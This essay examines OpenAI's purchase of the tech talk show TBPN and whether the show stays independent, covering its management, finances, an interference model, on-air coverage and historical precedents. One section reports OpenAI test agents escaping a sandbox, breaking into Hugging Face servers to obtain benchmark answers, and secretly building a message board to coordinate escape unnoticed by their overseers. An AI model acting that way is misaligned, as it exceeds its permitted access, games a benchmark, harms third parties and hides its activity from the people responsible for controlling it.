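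The reports on Hazelbaker's appointment do not say whether TBPN moved to her. Everything-PR's November listing of Lehane doesn't settle the matter, because Hazelbaker hadn't started yet and the listing may have repeated the April announcement. In April, OpenAI announced that TBPN would join the Strategy organization, not the communications department, which Lehane was running temporarily or would soon run. That makes it slightly more likely that TBPN stays with him.

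If Chris Lehane, who manages the show, stops running OpenAI's communications, The Decoder's objection will no longer literally apply. He will still be the company's top lobbyist, so his conflict of interest will arguably be greater when the show covers regulation, though smaller when it covers a botched product launch.

If TBPN moves to Hazelbaker, its manager will have no reported role in Leading the Future. But she answers to Brockman, who gave the super PAC $25 million and in April took charge of the products TBPN covers. OpenAI could also have Hazelbaker direct the hosts' marketing work while Lehane keeps the show. Coogan and Hays would then have two bosses, and a segment that pleased one could cause trouble with the other.

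## Money, second jobs and the reasons to interfere or hold back

Whoever manages TBPN will now set the budget of a show that used to pay for itself. TBPN took in about $5 million from advertising in 2025, made a profit and had no outside investors, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Axios repeated. Coogan and Hays therefore didn't sell to rescue a failing show.

They also expected it to grow quickly, though forecasts for 2026 vary. Axios gives a target of $15 million and Shontell gives one of about $30 million, while Digiday's *What OpenAI’s TBPN deal reveals about branded entertainment’s limits* put the show on track for more than $30 million. The lower figure may just be older. Axios links it to Abruscato's hiring, which PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* (2026) dates to September 2025, three months before TBPN and the New York Stock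 Exchange announced a partnership.

### From many sponsors to one payer

Besides the stock exchange, TBPN's sponsors included the financial technology companies Ramp and Plaid, as well as Google's Gemini division, according to *OpenAI bought a media company. Here's what that actually signals* in Shira's Newsletter. The Gemini deal was awkward even before the sale, because Google was paying TBPN to promote its chatbot while the hosts compared Google with OpenAI on air. On the day of the announcement, SiliconANGLE (2026) said it was unclear how the sale would affect the show's ability to win such contracts.

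OpenAI planned to wind down TBPN's advertising, but it is unclear whether TBPN has finished doing so. The Gemini sponsorship was unlikely to last anyway, since Google has little reason to fund a show owned by the maker of ChatGPT.

The sale probably made the show freer to criticize most of the companies it covers, because it no longer has sponsors. Post Alley's *OpenAI Buys a Media Company* (2026), a short history of who has paid for news, describes how marketers used to threaten to withhold advertising from outlets that didn't serve their interests. Coogan and Hays can now mock a bad product from Ramp without risking any income.

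It did the opposite for OpenAI, one of the companies they discuss most. Suppose TBPN had ten sponsors paying equal amounts. If a segment drove one away, the show would lose a tenth of its income, and Abruscato could offer the slot to one of that sponsor's competitors. Now OpenAI pays for everything, and he has no other funder to turn to. Rebuilding the advertising business would also get harder each year, as sponsors spent their budgets elsewhere.

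TBPN has also lost a financial reason to stay interesting and fair. When it depended on advertisers, becoming dull or obviously slanted would have lost it viewers and then money. In the week OpenAI bought the show, it announced a $122 billion funding round, about a thousand times the top of Frankel's range for the purchase price. It could keep paying for TBPN even if half the audience left, as long as the right investors kept watching.

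Hunt (2026), in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing*, is more relaxed about corporate owners. He runs media at HubSpot, a software company that has bought several newsletters and podcasts, so he has an interest in the argument. He says HubSpot leaves its outlets editorially independent and makes its money by turning their readers into customers. His worry about TBPN is branded content and advertising for companies like OpenAI, which he thinks would make independence difficult to sustain. By his reasoning, ending the advertising removes one danger. But OpenAI gave up perhaps $30 million a year in revenue by doing so, and it must expect something else in return.

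### The team's second job

Part of OpenAI's return on the purchase is the team's labour. In her memo, Simo praised TBPN's "comms and marketing instincts" and said the team had helped many brands market themselves online. According to TheWrap, the Journal reported that OpenAI would rely on TBPN's staff for communications and marketing. Lehane told Gold and Stelter that these skills would help as "we build out some of our own franchises and our own channels", which suggests that OpenAI was planning more programmes.

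Some observers thought the hosts' marketing work was the main point of the deal. Above Avalon's *Acquiring TBPN Is an OpenAI Hail Mary Pass* argued that OpenAI was looking for a way to reach consumers and hoped two podcasters with marketing experience could find one, which the site thought unlikely. Shontell suggested that the hosts might fill the gap left by OpenAI's departed communications chief. If OpenAI did pay mostly for marketing talent, it would have a reason to put marketing ahead of the show whenever the two competed for the hosts' time.

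The public does not know what work the team has done in this second job since April. OpenAI hired Hazelbaker to run its communications department, so the hosts did not take that over. They may have advised on a few launches, or they may have spent half of each week on campaigns. The difference matters a great deal for the show, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a short description of their duties.

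OpenAI's advertising business creates a conflict of interest for TBPN. The company began selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 and had more than 600 advertisers by late March, according to PPC Land. Many of TBPN's viewers run companies that buy advertising. Suppose OpenAI asks Coogan and Hays to help pitch ChatGPT ads to startup founders, and a month later some of those founders complain that the ads don't work. The complaints would be a good story for TBPN, but the hosts would be judging a campaign they had helped design, in front of its intended audience and the colleagues they had worked with. PPC Land concluded that a show inside OpenAI can't be a credible source on this business, regardless of the contract's terms.

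Covering a rival lab would be even harder. If Anthropic released a model in the same week as OpenAI, hosts who had sat in OpenAI's planning meetings would know which of Claude's weaknesses their employer hoped people would talk about. The hosts might raise those weaknesses because the weaknesses were important, or because the hosts had heard about them all week.

Newspapers have traditionally dealt with this by separating the people who sell advertising from the people who write the news. That is difficult in an 11-person company whose hosts are the marketing talent. OpenAI could still give the outside work to Abruscato and the producers, or at least keep the hosts away from any product they are likely to discuss. Simo's memo doesn't rule this out, though she welcomed the whole team's marketing skills, and Gold and Stelter understood Lehane to mean the hosts.

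In the hosts' defence, they never claimed to stand apart from business. They promoted sponsors before the sale and told the New York Times they didn't consider themselves journalists. Their viewers probably forgive a good deal of promotion. But while viewers could recognize a Gemini advertisement, they can't tell which of the hosts' opinions began in a marketing meeting.

### Shares and the stock-market listing

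The hosts' pay and the split of the purchase price between cash and OpenAI shares are not public. Since TBPN had no outside investors, most of the payment presumably went to its founders. Technology companies often pay for acquisitions partly in stock and usually grant employees shares that vest over several years, so Coogan and Hays very likely own some OpenAI shares.

If they do hold shares, the listing matters to them personally. OpenAI filed its draft papers on 8 June 2026 but warned that a listing "may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). Hawley's *OpenAI Files Confidential IPO at $852B Valuation* (2026) reported that in the meantime the company was planning a tender offer, which would let employees sell shares at a company valuation of $852 billion. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI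 Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in its current fundraising and had cut the amount it aimed to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

OpenAI has a much stronger reason than the hosts to slant coverage for the sake of its share price. Suppose a host owns $5 million in shares and a year of friendly coverage raises OpenAI's value by 0.01 percent. The host gains $500, which is little reason to talk up the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI's shareholders together gain $125 million, as much as the show may have cost.

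Shares that a host has not yet earned could influence him more, because he might forfeit them if he left or lost his job, whatever happened to the share price. He might forfeit any held-back part of the purchase price in the same way.

The listing also makes TBPN's small audience more valuable. Professional investors watch the show, and OpenAI has just found them harder to persuade than it expected. Anthropic's shares are already listed, so viewers can trade them while employees of its biggest competitor discuss its prospects. A sceptical segment about Anthropic could be fair and still help OpenAI, which wants money from the same investors.

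### Lehane's case for leaving the show alone

Lehane replies that interference would be bad business. He told Semafor that the show would be more effective "the more it's recognized and understood to be independent".

This argument is reasonable, because investors discount OpenAI's praise for its own coding tool but may listen when Hays praises it a month after calling another OpenAI product a mess. Each criticism that OpenAI tolerates makes later compliments more believable, so a patient owner should welcome some bad reviews. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, made the same point as a warning when she told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public republished, that an audience may take an outlet less seriously if it looks like "a PR vehicle". Digiday argued that the show had been valuable because it didn't feel owned, and that only the audience could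 decide whether the sale had changed that.

Lehane's example, the resurgence of X under Elon Musk, was weaker than his argument. Defector recalled that one of Musk's first acts after buying the platform was to ban journalists who had covered the company.

Mike Isaac, who covers Silicon Valley for the New York Times and profiled the hosts in 2025, saw the purchase differently. In a post quoted by Gold and Stelter, he noted that consumers were growing more sceptical about AI's effects on society and concluded, "I see this as a marketing expense." The circumstances support his view. Palazzolo reports in *Why OpenAI's Fidji Simo Bought the TBPN Podcast* that the deal followed a series of public relations stumbles, and Lehane himself told Gold and Stelter it was about messaging.

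Isaac and Lehane could both be right, since a company can spend its marketing budget on something independent if that works best. But companies cut or change marketing that doesn't produce results. If a year of candid discussion didn't improve investors' opinion of OpenAI, Lehane's argument would give the company no reason to continue. He also told Gold and Stelter that TBPN's strength was explaining the "how and the why" of AI, not breaking news. A show like that would rarely need its independence, so the promise is easy for OpenAI to keep.

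OpenAI benefits when viewers believe TBPN is independent, but they could still believe it after a manager quietly asked the hosts to drop a story. So Lehane's incentive protects the show only to the extent that interference is likely to become public.

### A simple model of interference

A small model shows how much depends on this. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an OpenAI executive is thinking of ordering TBPN to drop a story. Let G be the company's gain if the story doesn't air, L the credibility it loses if viewers learn of the order, and p the probability that they do. OpenAI gets G either way and loses L only if the order becomes public. An owner who cares about nothing else interferes when

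G > p × L

If L is 100 and p is 0.5, the expected loss is 50. On an ordinary day, killing a segment about a clumsy product launch might be worth 5, so the executive leaves the show alone. In a crisis, such as a damaging leak in the week before the listing, silence might be worth 80, so the executive interferes. The other rows of the table change one or more of these assumptions.

| Situation | G | p | L | p × L | Interfere? |
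|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | No |
| Crisis | 80 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| Crisis in which a cover-up would double the damage | 80 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | No |
| Embarrassing story, order to the whole team | 20 | 0.69 | 100 | 69 | No |
| Embarrassing story, quiet word to one host | 20 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Yes |
| Ordinary day, viewers already distrust the show | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | Yes |

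Going by the first two rows, Lehane's argument holds for nearly every broadcast but fails when viewers most need an independent show. OpenAI could therefore leave TBPN alone for 200 days and still intervene on the 201st. While a long record without interference is good evidence about ordinary days, it is fairly weak evidence of how OpenAI would act in a crisis.

The crisis result isn't inevitable, though, because L might be much higher during a scandal than at other times. When people find out that a company hid bad news, the hiding often becomes a bigger story than the news itself.

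The two rows on the embarrassing story differ only in how many people know about the order. If each person told has a 10% chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the chance that someone talks is 10% when the executive tells only Coogan and about 69% (1 − 0.9¹¹) when the executive tells all 11 members of the team. Real colleagues influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a private word is clearly safer for the owner than a written instruction.

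In the last row, viewers trust the show so little that OpenAI would lose almost no credibility by interfering. This would be the case if Defector is right that TBPN was always marketing. Hunt, defending corporate ownership, writes that audiences don't care who signs the cheques as long as the people they trust keep producing something worthwhile. If viewers also wouldn't mind an occasional dropped story, Lehane would risk less by dropping one.

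The model also treats OpenAI as a single person, but individual executives make its decisions. An executive who kills an unfavorable story has less bad press to deal with that week. The loss of credibility may come a year later, when that executive has a different job, and it mostly hurts the company and the hosts. An executive could therefore interfere even when doing so is bad for OpenAI.

### Why self-censorship escapes the model

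The model covers only orders that somebody could reveal, but a host could hold back without one. Suppose Hays reads one morning that OpenAI's newest AI model has done badly in an outside test. He remembers that he is meeting the product team at four o'clock. The test strikes him as a bit technical, and he opens the show with a chipmaker's results instead. OpenAI gets all of G without risking any of L, because nobody there did anything and there is no message to leak.

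In TBPN's transcript of the 2 April broadcast, the hosts joke about how hard it would be to have somebody approve each sentence of a live show, but Hays made his choice before the broadcast began.

He may not have censored himself at all. A three-hour programme leaves out most of the day's technology news, and the chipmaker's results may have been the better story. If a viewer asked, he could sincerely deny any influence and be wrong.

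The hosts have reasons to resist interference. Their reputations will outlast their jobs at OpenAI, and viewers who decided they had gone soft might not follow them to another show. They might even overcorrect and be harsher on OpenAI to prove they can. The sale has probably also made them rich enough not to need their salaries, but money doesn't make it easier to criticize people they work with every week, or an old backer like Altman.

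Sincere agreement can also be mistaken for self-censorship. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026) says the hosts' analysis is close to what the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic want from AI regulation, and calls this "hardly surprising" given who bought the show. Ownership might explain why the hosts agree with OpenAI, but not why they agree with Anthropic. Coogan and Hays already called themselves "tech-positive" before the sale.

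A single missing segment therefore proves very little. A pattern would be more informative, especially if it appeared in coverage of similar events at two companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic each suffered a comparable security breach, and TBPN spent an hour on Anthropic's and four minutes on OpenAI's, viewers would have good reason to suspect bias, even if nobody at OpenAI had intervened.

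## What TBPN has broadcast about OpenAI and its competitors

Before OpenAI bought it, TBPN was friendly to nearly the whole technology industry and broadcast little criticism of it. Michigan Public described its usual content as "friendly interviews with tech titans". On the day of the sale, Coogan told viewers that TBPN was "never in the scoop industry". Hays added that when companies offered the show an exclusive, the hosts would tell them to take it to the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times or Bloomberg. TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* took this as a sign that TBPN was unlikely to uncover anything unflattering about OpenAI or its competitors.

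### Peers's argument that independence is irrelevant

Martin Peers of The Information considers OpenAI's promise of editorial independence irrelevant to a show that specialized in "schmoozy interviews" with chief executives. PPC Land made a similar argument. Guests came on the show because they expected friendly treatment, so the value of the promise depends on how often the hosts would have challenged OpenAI anyway.

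This is a good argument about hard questions, but hosts who never ask them can still favour one company through their choice of guests and stories. On 5 February 2026, two months before the sale, the guests on TBPN's *Sam Altman on Codex 5.3 Launch, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas* (2026) included both Altman and Douglas, who works for Anthropic. If TBPN now gave Altman the same warm interview but stopped inviting Douglas, OpenAI would gain an advantage with the investors who watch, even though no interview had become softer. The hosts also choose which story opens the show and how long they spend on it. On 2 March, TBPN's *Anthropic vs DoW, Ben Thompson Joins, Ellison Says The Biggest Number* (2026) opened with nearly 39 minutes on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

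The show was sometimes harsh before the sale, too. In his statement for the announcement, which OpenAI published, Hays said that TBPN had been "critical of the industry at times". The title of a February episode, *Big Tech to Pay for Power, Anthropic Abandons Safety, the Adoption Paradox* (Coogan and Hays, 2026), included a harsh judgement of a rival lab. If they had used that title in May, many people would have blamed OpenAI for it.

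### What the hosts said on 2 April

On the day of the sale, Coogan spoke openly on air about how Altman had helped him. In TBPN's half-hour cut of that broadcast, he says a funding round for his first company stalled when he was in his early twenties. He emailed Altman, who called him and resolved the problem in about five minutes. Coogan concluded that Altman was "founder friendly". Altman was also president of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains startups, when Coogan took his second company through it.

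Viewers therefore learned more about why Coogan might be biased than about the arrangement itself. Coogan read out Simo's whole memo, including the sentences about using the team's talents outside the show and reporting to Lehane, but neither host discussed how having a communications job or a lobbyist as a boss might affect their coverage. Hays said that everyone they had met at OpenAI was committed to getting AI right and that "pretty much everything" about the show would stay the same. The hosts then thanked their staff, guests and sponsors at length and moved on to NASA's Artemis II mission.

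Coogan also said he was excited about competition in AI. He compared himself to an investor who doesn't mind when another firm backs a great company, and said he cared most about the American AI industry as a whole. If he means it, he has no reason to disparage Anthropic or Google, but he does have a reason to be gentle with all the American labs when critics attack them together, much as he was before.

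### Guests from rival labs

Coogan said in the same broadcast that Altman was the first head of an AI lab to come on the show. Coogan hoped that "other lab leads" would follow. Axios doubted they would and thought TBPN might instead start to feature OpenAI's partners and investors, as company-owned programmes often do.

Meta's Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Douglas both appeared on TBPN before the sale. It is unclear whether anyone from Anthropic, Google, Meta or Musk's AI company has appeared since. Finding out would mean going through the guest lists of the roughly 170 live shows TBPN has broadcast since the sale, and only one, from an August episode, has been checked. Whether any rival lab has publicly refused an invitation has not been checked either.

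The August episode, TBPN's *SpaceX SPV Gone Wrong, Intel's Comeback, Dylan Field Joins*, aired on the 6th and had six guests, none from OpenAI or a rival lab. Three came from startups or investment: Aditya Agarwal of the venture firm South Park Commons, Chris Power of the manufacturer Hadrian, and Christian Mochen, who makes small motors for drones. The others were the chief executives of Expedia, The Atlantic and Figma.

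Those last three guests aren't enough to confirm Axios's prediction, even though their companies have all had dealings with OpenAI. The Atlantic licenses its articles to OpenAI, and Expedia and Figma were among the first companies with apps inside ChatGPT. But OpenAI has agreements with so many large companies that a random list of prominent chief executives would probably include a few of its partners. Figma was also sponsoring the show before the sale. Testing the prediction would require comparing the six guests with a few months of guest lists from 2025.

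Even a complete guest list would be hard to interpret. If nobody from Google appeared for six months, Google might have refused, or TBPN might not have asked, and only the second would be an editorial decision. TBPN could easily clear this up, since one team member, whom Coogan called Nick on air, deals with 99% of the guests. His records of invitations and refusals would show whether the hosts had kept trying.

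### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, less than a month after the sale. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owned a rival lab, accused it of betraying its original mission when it added a for-profit arm. Coogan and Hays were OpenAI employees by the time of the trial.

At the end of the trial's first week, TBPN's hosts interviewed Mike Isaac, who was covering it for the New York Times. A month earlier, Isaac had publicly called OpenAI's purchase of TBPN a marketing expense. Inviting him counts in the show's favour, since the hosts could easily have found a commentator who liked the deal.

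The conversation lasts about half an hour in TBPN's transcript, and much of it is about life in the courtroom, with Isaac describing queuing from dawn and a spectator who fell asleep. When the hosts turned to the case, their questions were harder on Musk than on OpenAI. Hays asked how Musk could call an expert to testify about the dangers of AI while trying to build the biggest computing cluster possible, and whether this might backfire. Coogan doubted that keeping OpenAI a nonprofit would have prevented an AI race, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's own company would still have been competing. Isaac thought both points were fair.

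Isaac also summarized OpenAI's defence that Musk had always known about its plans and was suing because his own AI company had fallen behind. Neither host questioned this. They could have asked how OpenAI justified changing from a charity to a company worth $852 billion, which was roughly Musk's complaint.

The hosts were not always hostile to Musk. Isaac had reported the day before that Musk admitted in court that his company had partly distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained its own AI on their answers. Coogan compared this to a carmaker test-driving a rival's car, though he added that there was a limit to what was acceptable. Hays said that buying Twitter seemed to have worked out well for Musk. The hosts also had a practical reason to be polite, because most of TBPN's audience watches on X, which Musk owns. *The AI Sector’s Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026)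 warned that Musk might use X's algorithm to hide the show from viewers.

The imbalance may also have an innocent explanation. Musk's side was presenting its case that week and Musk had been on the stand, so most of the news was about him. The hosts' questions from the weeks when OpenAI's executives testified would be a better test. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Because that ruling was about timing, it doesn't show that the hosts were right not to question OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

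Hays seemed most worried about the industry's image. He found it "depressing" to see these groups fighting when the public already thought so badly of AI, and Coogan predicted that lines from the testimony would end up on a Bernie Sanders postcard. OpenAI has the same worry and bought TBPN partly because of it. But Hays already held a similar view before the sale, when he told the New Yorker that AI companies ought to explain themselves better.

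### The Hugging Face hack

On 9 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform for open AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unknown agents, and on 21 July OpenAI took responsibility, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The story was very embarrassing for OpenAI, which owns TBPN.

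TBPN led with the story the next day. In *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science’s Golden Age* (2026), a 32-minute cut of the 22 July broadcast, the hosts spent about 14 minutes on the hack, with no guests. Coogan said plainly that an OpenAI test had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked another company to get the answers to a benchmark. He pointed out that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused to help. He also read out advice from Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who thought OpenAI should have had its models look for weaknesses in its own systems first.

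The hosts' colleague Tyler, who builds the show's software and often joins in on air, defended OpenAI's model. He said the test was designed to see whether the model could exploit security flaws, so its instructions had more or less told it to cheat. Coogan disagreed, saying that a UFC fighter may punch his opponent but not the referee, and that it was reasonable to say the model had gone too far. He also said a popular joke, in which someone tells a computer to hack a system and is amazed when it does, didn't apply because nobody had told this model to hack Hugging Face.

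Some of the 14 minutes were more favorable to OpenAI. Hays said that if you told a five-year-old to hack the Federal Reserve and the child managed it, you would at least be impressed. Coogan said AI products are very cautious by the time they reach customers. As an example, he said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had been "very, very careful" when he asked it to send him a text message.

Nobody in the cut asked why OpenAI had taken five days to come forward after Hugging Face did, or when it first knew. Two days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Coogan and Tyler noticed that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the model, but they discussed this as outsiders would, although the people who ran the test were now their colleagues. Tyler expected full reports in a week or two.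 The cut leaves out most of a three-hour broadcast, so somebody may have asked tougher questions later that day.

On 6 August the hosts returned to the story for about eight and a half minutes, after two OpenAI employees had spoken about it at Black Hat, a security conference. According to TBPN's transcript, Coogan told viewers that the agents built a message board to help one another escape the sandbox, and that this went "completely unnoticed by the humans running OpenAI". Few corporate channels would broadcast that about their own management. He joked for much of the segment, though, and suggested that the agents just wanted a water cooler.

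Coogan also passed over the most awkward point in his own material, that OpenAI seems to have known its agents were getting around its controls shortly before they attacked another company. He said that OpenAI discovered the message board after an outage on 4 July and wiped the system, and that the agents were exchanging messages again within days. By Fortune's dates, they broke into Hugging Face on 9 July. Coogan did not ask why the tests were still running. He wished good luck to everyone working on the problem and went on to a story about SpaceX shares.

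This could be self-censorship, but Coogan may not have connected the dates, and TBPN had rarely asked anyone tough questions before the sale. Peers would probably say this is the show he described. Still, his argument doesn't fully explain the coverage, because a show that only promoted OpenAI would have given the hack two minutes or skipped it.

### What the hosts said about Anthropic

The July cut also covers an accusation by Michael Kratzios, the White House's science and technology adviser, that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had secretly distilled Anthropic's models. Coogan broadly agreed with the White House that such distillation was unacceptable, and he sympathetically compared Anthropic to Metallica, the band that lost money to music piracy. He also relayed the complaint that Anthropic had trained its models on other people's writing. Hays was less sympathetic and called Anthropic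 "litigious", citing its lawsuit against a customer over a logo.

The hosts had been more understanding of Anthropic in January. In TBPN's transcript of *Clawdbot’s name change, Meta’s new pricing plan, Tyler’s 21st birthday* (2026), they discussed Anthropic's request that a developer rename his popular AI agent, Clawdbot, because the name sounded like Claude. One host said he fully understood, since a company that doesn't enforce a trademark can lose it.

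This change may not be due to the new owner. Suing a customer is harsher than making a request that the developer granted almost at once, so someone could consistently defend the request and dislike the lawsuit. With hundreds of hours of talk to choose from, it is also easy to find two remarks that make the hosts look biased in either direction.

Two later stories would also be useful tests of TBPN's independence: the September dispute over credit for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model. TBPN's episodes on them have not been checked, so neither story counts for or against the show here.

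### Do the hosts tell viewers who owns the show?

In the Isaac interview, the July cut and the August segment on the hack, nobody tells viewers that OpenAI owns TBPN. The hosts may have said so elsewhere in those broadcasts, and a transcript wouldn't include an on-screen caption. Many regular viewers already know about the sale. But TBPN posts interviews and short clips separately, and someone who saw only the Isaac interview wouldn't learn from the conversation that the hosts worked for one of the parties.

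In the July cut, while discussing whether venture capitalists want a few companies to dominate AI, Hays advised viewers to look up an investor's portfolio before taking the investor's opinion seriously, and to "understand their biases". This was good advice and a natural moment to mention his own employer, but he did not. Earlier, during the segment on the hack, he had said that with Codex "pretty much anyone can build any software". Hays may well believe that, but a viewer would still want to know that OpenAI makes Codex and pays him.

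TBPN's written notes for the full 6 August episode come a little closer to disclosure. They list Codex, with a link to OpenAI's website, among the products and companies that make the show possible. But the list is of sponsors, with Codex last, after Shopify, so a reader would reasonably conclude that OpenAI was an advertiser rather than the show's owner.

The same list shows that TBPN had not finished winding down its advertising by August. TBPN named 29 sponsors on the day of the sale, including Google's Gemini, and still named ten in August besides Codex. Gemini was gone, but Ramp remained. Figma was also listed, on a day when its chief executive was a guest.

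Fixing this would take almost no effort. A host could say "OpenAI owns this show" at the start of any segment on OpenAI or a rival lab, and the editors could keep that sentence in the clips.

### How to count fairly

Peers, Defector and Axios gave their opinions within a day or so of the sale, before there was any coverage under OpenAI's ownership to count. I have not checked whether anyone has since published a systematic count. Making one would be tedious but not especially difficult, because TBPN posts full episodes and its show notes often list when each segment starts.

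The researchers would first need a rule for what makes a segment critical. They could count a segment as critical if a host states or relays a serious fault in the company's conduct or products and the hosts don't spend most of the segment excusing it. Both segments on the hack would probably qualify, despite the jokes. The researchers should score tone and airtime separately, or eight light-hearted minutes would count the same as forty angry ones. They should also use full episodes, since whoever edits the half-hour cuts also makes editorial choices.

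The people who score the segments shouldn't know whether TBPN broadcast them before or after the sale. Removing the date isn't enough, because a mention of GPT-5.6 would still reveal the period. The researchers could replace the names of companies and models with neutral labels and then ask the scorers to guess the period. If they guessed right much more than half the time, the segments would still contain clues to when they were broadcast.

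Two people should score each segment independently. If each calls 20% of segments critical, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 90%, they have achieved about 69% of the possible improvement over chance, a measure known as Cohen's kappa. That is decent agreement, though it suggests that the scoring rule could be clearer.

Simply comparing the show before and after April could still mislead, because the news changed too. OpenAI's agents hadn't yet hacked anyone in 2025, for example. If TBPN's hosts criticized OpenAI as often in the summer of 2026 as they had a year earlier, they may have gone easier on it, since there was more to criticize. A fall in criticism might also mean only that OpenAI had a quiet few months.

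Comparing coverage of OpenAI with coverage of its rivals helps account for news that affects the whole industry, such as a general panic about AI and jobs, but not for bad news about OpenAI alone. For that, the count needs a control, such as another daily technology show that OpenAI doesn't own. The Information's TITV is a good candidate because it streams every weekday at 10 a.m. Pacific time, an hour before TBPN, and covers many of the same stories. In its *SpaceXAI Exodus, OpenAI’s Apple Partnership Sours* (2026), for example, a reporter discussed the closing statements in Musk's lawsuit.

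The table gives an invented example of how the control could change the result. Each figure is the share of segments that are critical.

| Coverage | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBPN on OpenAI | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| TBPN on rival labs | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Control show on OpenAI | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Control show on rival labs | 30% | 30% | 0 |

TBPN's coverage showed no apparent change. But the control show became much more critical of OpenAI and no more critical of its rivals, which suggests that OpenAI had earned the extra criticism. TBPN's coverage of OpenAI was therefore 20 points gentler than expected from the news.

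This conclusion assumes that the two shows would have reacted to the news in the same way if OpenAI had never bought TBPN. That is doubtful, because TITV's presenters are journalists who look for scoops, and they may always have reacted more strongly to scandals. Comparing how both shows treated bad news about OpenAI in 2025 would help test this. Peers, who thinks little of TBPN's independence, is also a senior editor at The Information and appears on TITV. A second control show would make the result less dependent on one newsroom's opinion of OpenAI.

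The sample also has to be large enough. Suppose 20% of TBPN's segments on OpenAI were critical before the sale and 10% have been since. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing had changed, the researchers would need this many segments from each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle term measures how much the two shares vary randomly. The last term is the square of the fall, so the number of segments needed rises quickly as the fall gets smaller. About 200 segments per period are enough to detect a fall from 20% to 10%, while a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900.

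If TBPN airs one OpenAI segment per broadcast, it will have produced 200 since the sale by early January 2027. That is only enough to compare its OpenAI coverage before and after the sale. Including coverage of rival labs would raise the requirement to about 450 segments in each of four groups, assuming criticism of those labs stayed at 20%, because each group adds random variation. Adding a control show with similar rates would raise it to about 950 segments in each of eight groups.

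Segments on the same story also tend to resemble one another. Four discussions of the Hugging Face hack don't give four independent readings of the hosts' attitude, so even more segments are needed. A count finished in early 2027 could therefore detect a collapse in criticism of OpenAI, but a slight softening could go undetected for years.

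## How earlier owners treated outlets that covered them

When Lehane defended the purchase of TBPN to Gold and Stelter, one precedent he cited was MSNBC, the news channel and website that Microsoft launched with NBC in 1996. The US government sued Microsoft two years later, so the company's own outlets had to cover one of the biggest business stories of the decade. Outlets owned by News Corp, the cryptocurrency exchange Bullish, Jeff Bezos and Michael Bloomberg have since had to cover their owners too.

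### Microsoft on trial

Microsoft reportedly invested $220 million for its half of MSNBC, according to Directions on Microsoft's *MSNBC, Jupiter Divestments* (2006). NBC owned the other half and had a reputation in news to protect, so Microsoft couldn't give orders as freely as a sole owner could. It is unclear what the partners agreed about coverage of Microsoft, but MSNBC's *Just what is an operating system?* (1997) disclosed that Microsoft was a partner in MSNBC. The article covered the dispute behind the later lawsuit, over whether Microsoft's web browser was a separate product or part of Windows.

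MSNBC also carried a report on the settlement talks that described "a classic display of Microsoft pugnacity". Smith posted an extract on Linux.com, a site devoted to a rival operating system, and asked, "Is MSNBC allowed to say this?"

At least one accusation of interference was false. The Register's *MSNBC doctors anti-MS WSJ story* (2001) accused MSNBC of rewriting a Wall Street Journal article in Microsoft's favour, for instance by removing the admission that Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, still ran partly on a competitor's software. Techdirt's *MSNBC Changes WSJ Story About Microsoft* (2001) repeated the charge, then withdrew it because MSNBC had posted an earlier version of the Journal's own story. People who distrust an owner can easily mistake ordinary editing for interference, and could do so with a TBPN clip.

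Slate, an online magazine about politics and culture, is a closer match for TBPN. Microsoft was its only owner, and it still had only about 30 employees when Microsoft sold it in 2004 (Directions on Microsoft, 2004). Its editorial independence seems to have rested on an informal promise. At the launch, founding editor Michael Kinsley told readers that Microsoft had "made all the right noises" and that he looked forward to testing its "hands-off commitment" (Friedrich, 2014, *Welcome to 1996. What Is This Newfangled Website, Slate?*). Slate began with an easy test, a debate about whether Microsoft had too much power. One of the five debaters was Steve Ballmer, a senior Microsoft executive, who argued that people had spent the past year asking whether the company could even survive the internet (Ballmer, 1996, *Committee Of Correspondence*).

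Microsoft's antitrust trial, which ran from October 1998 to June 1999 according to the Justice Department, was the harder test. During the trial, Kinsley wrote an article attacking Robert Bork, a former judge. Netscape, Microsoft's main rival in browsers, had hired Bork to argue its side in public, and Kinsley accused him of contradicting his own book on antitrust law. Bork answered in *Browser Bork Replies* that Kinsley's attack "follows the Microsoft line". Kinsley replied that he had consulted nobody at Microsoft outside Slate and that the company hadn't known about the article until it appeared.

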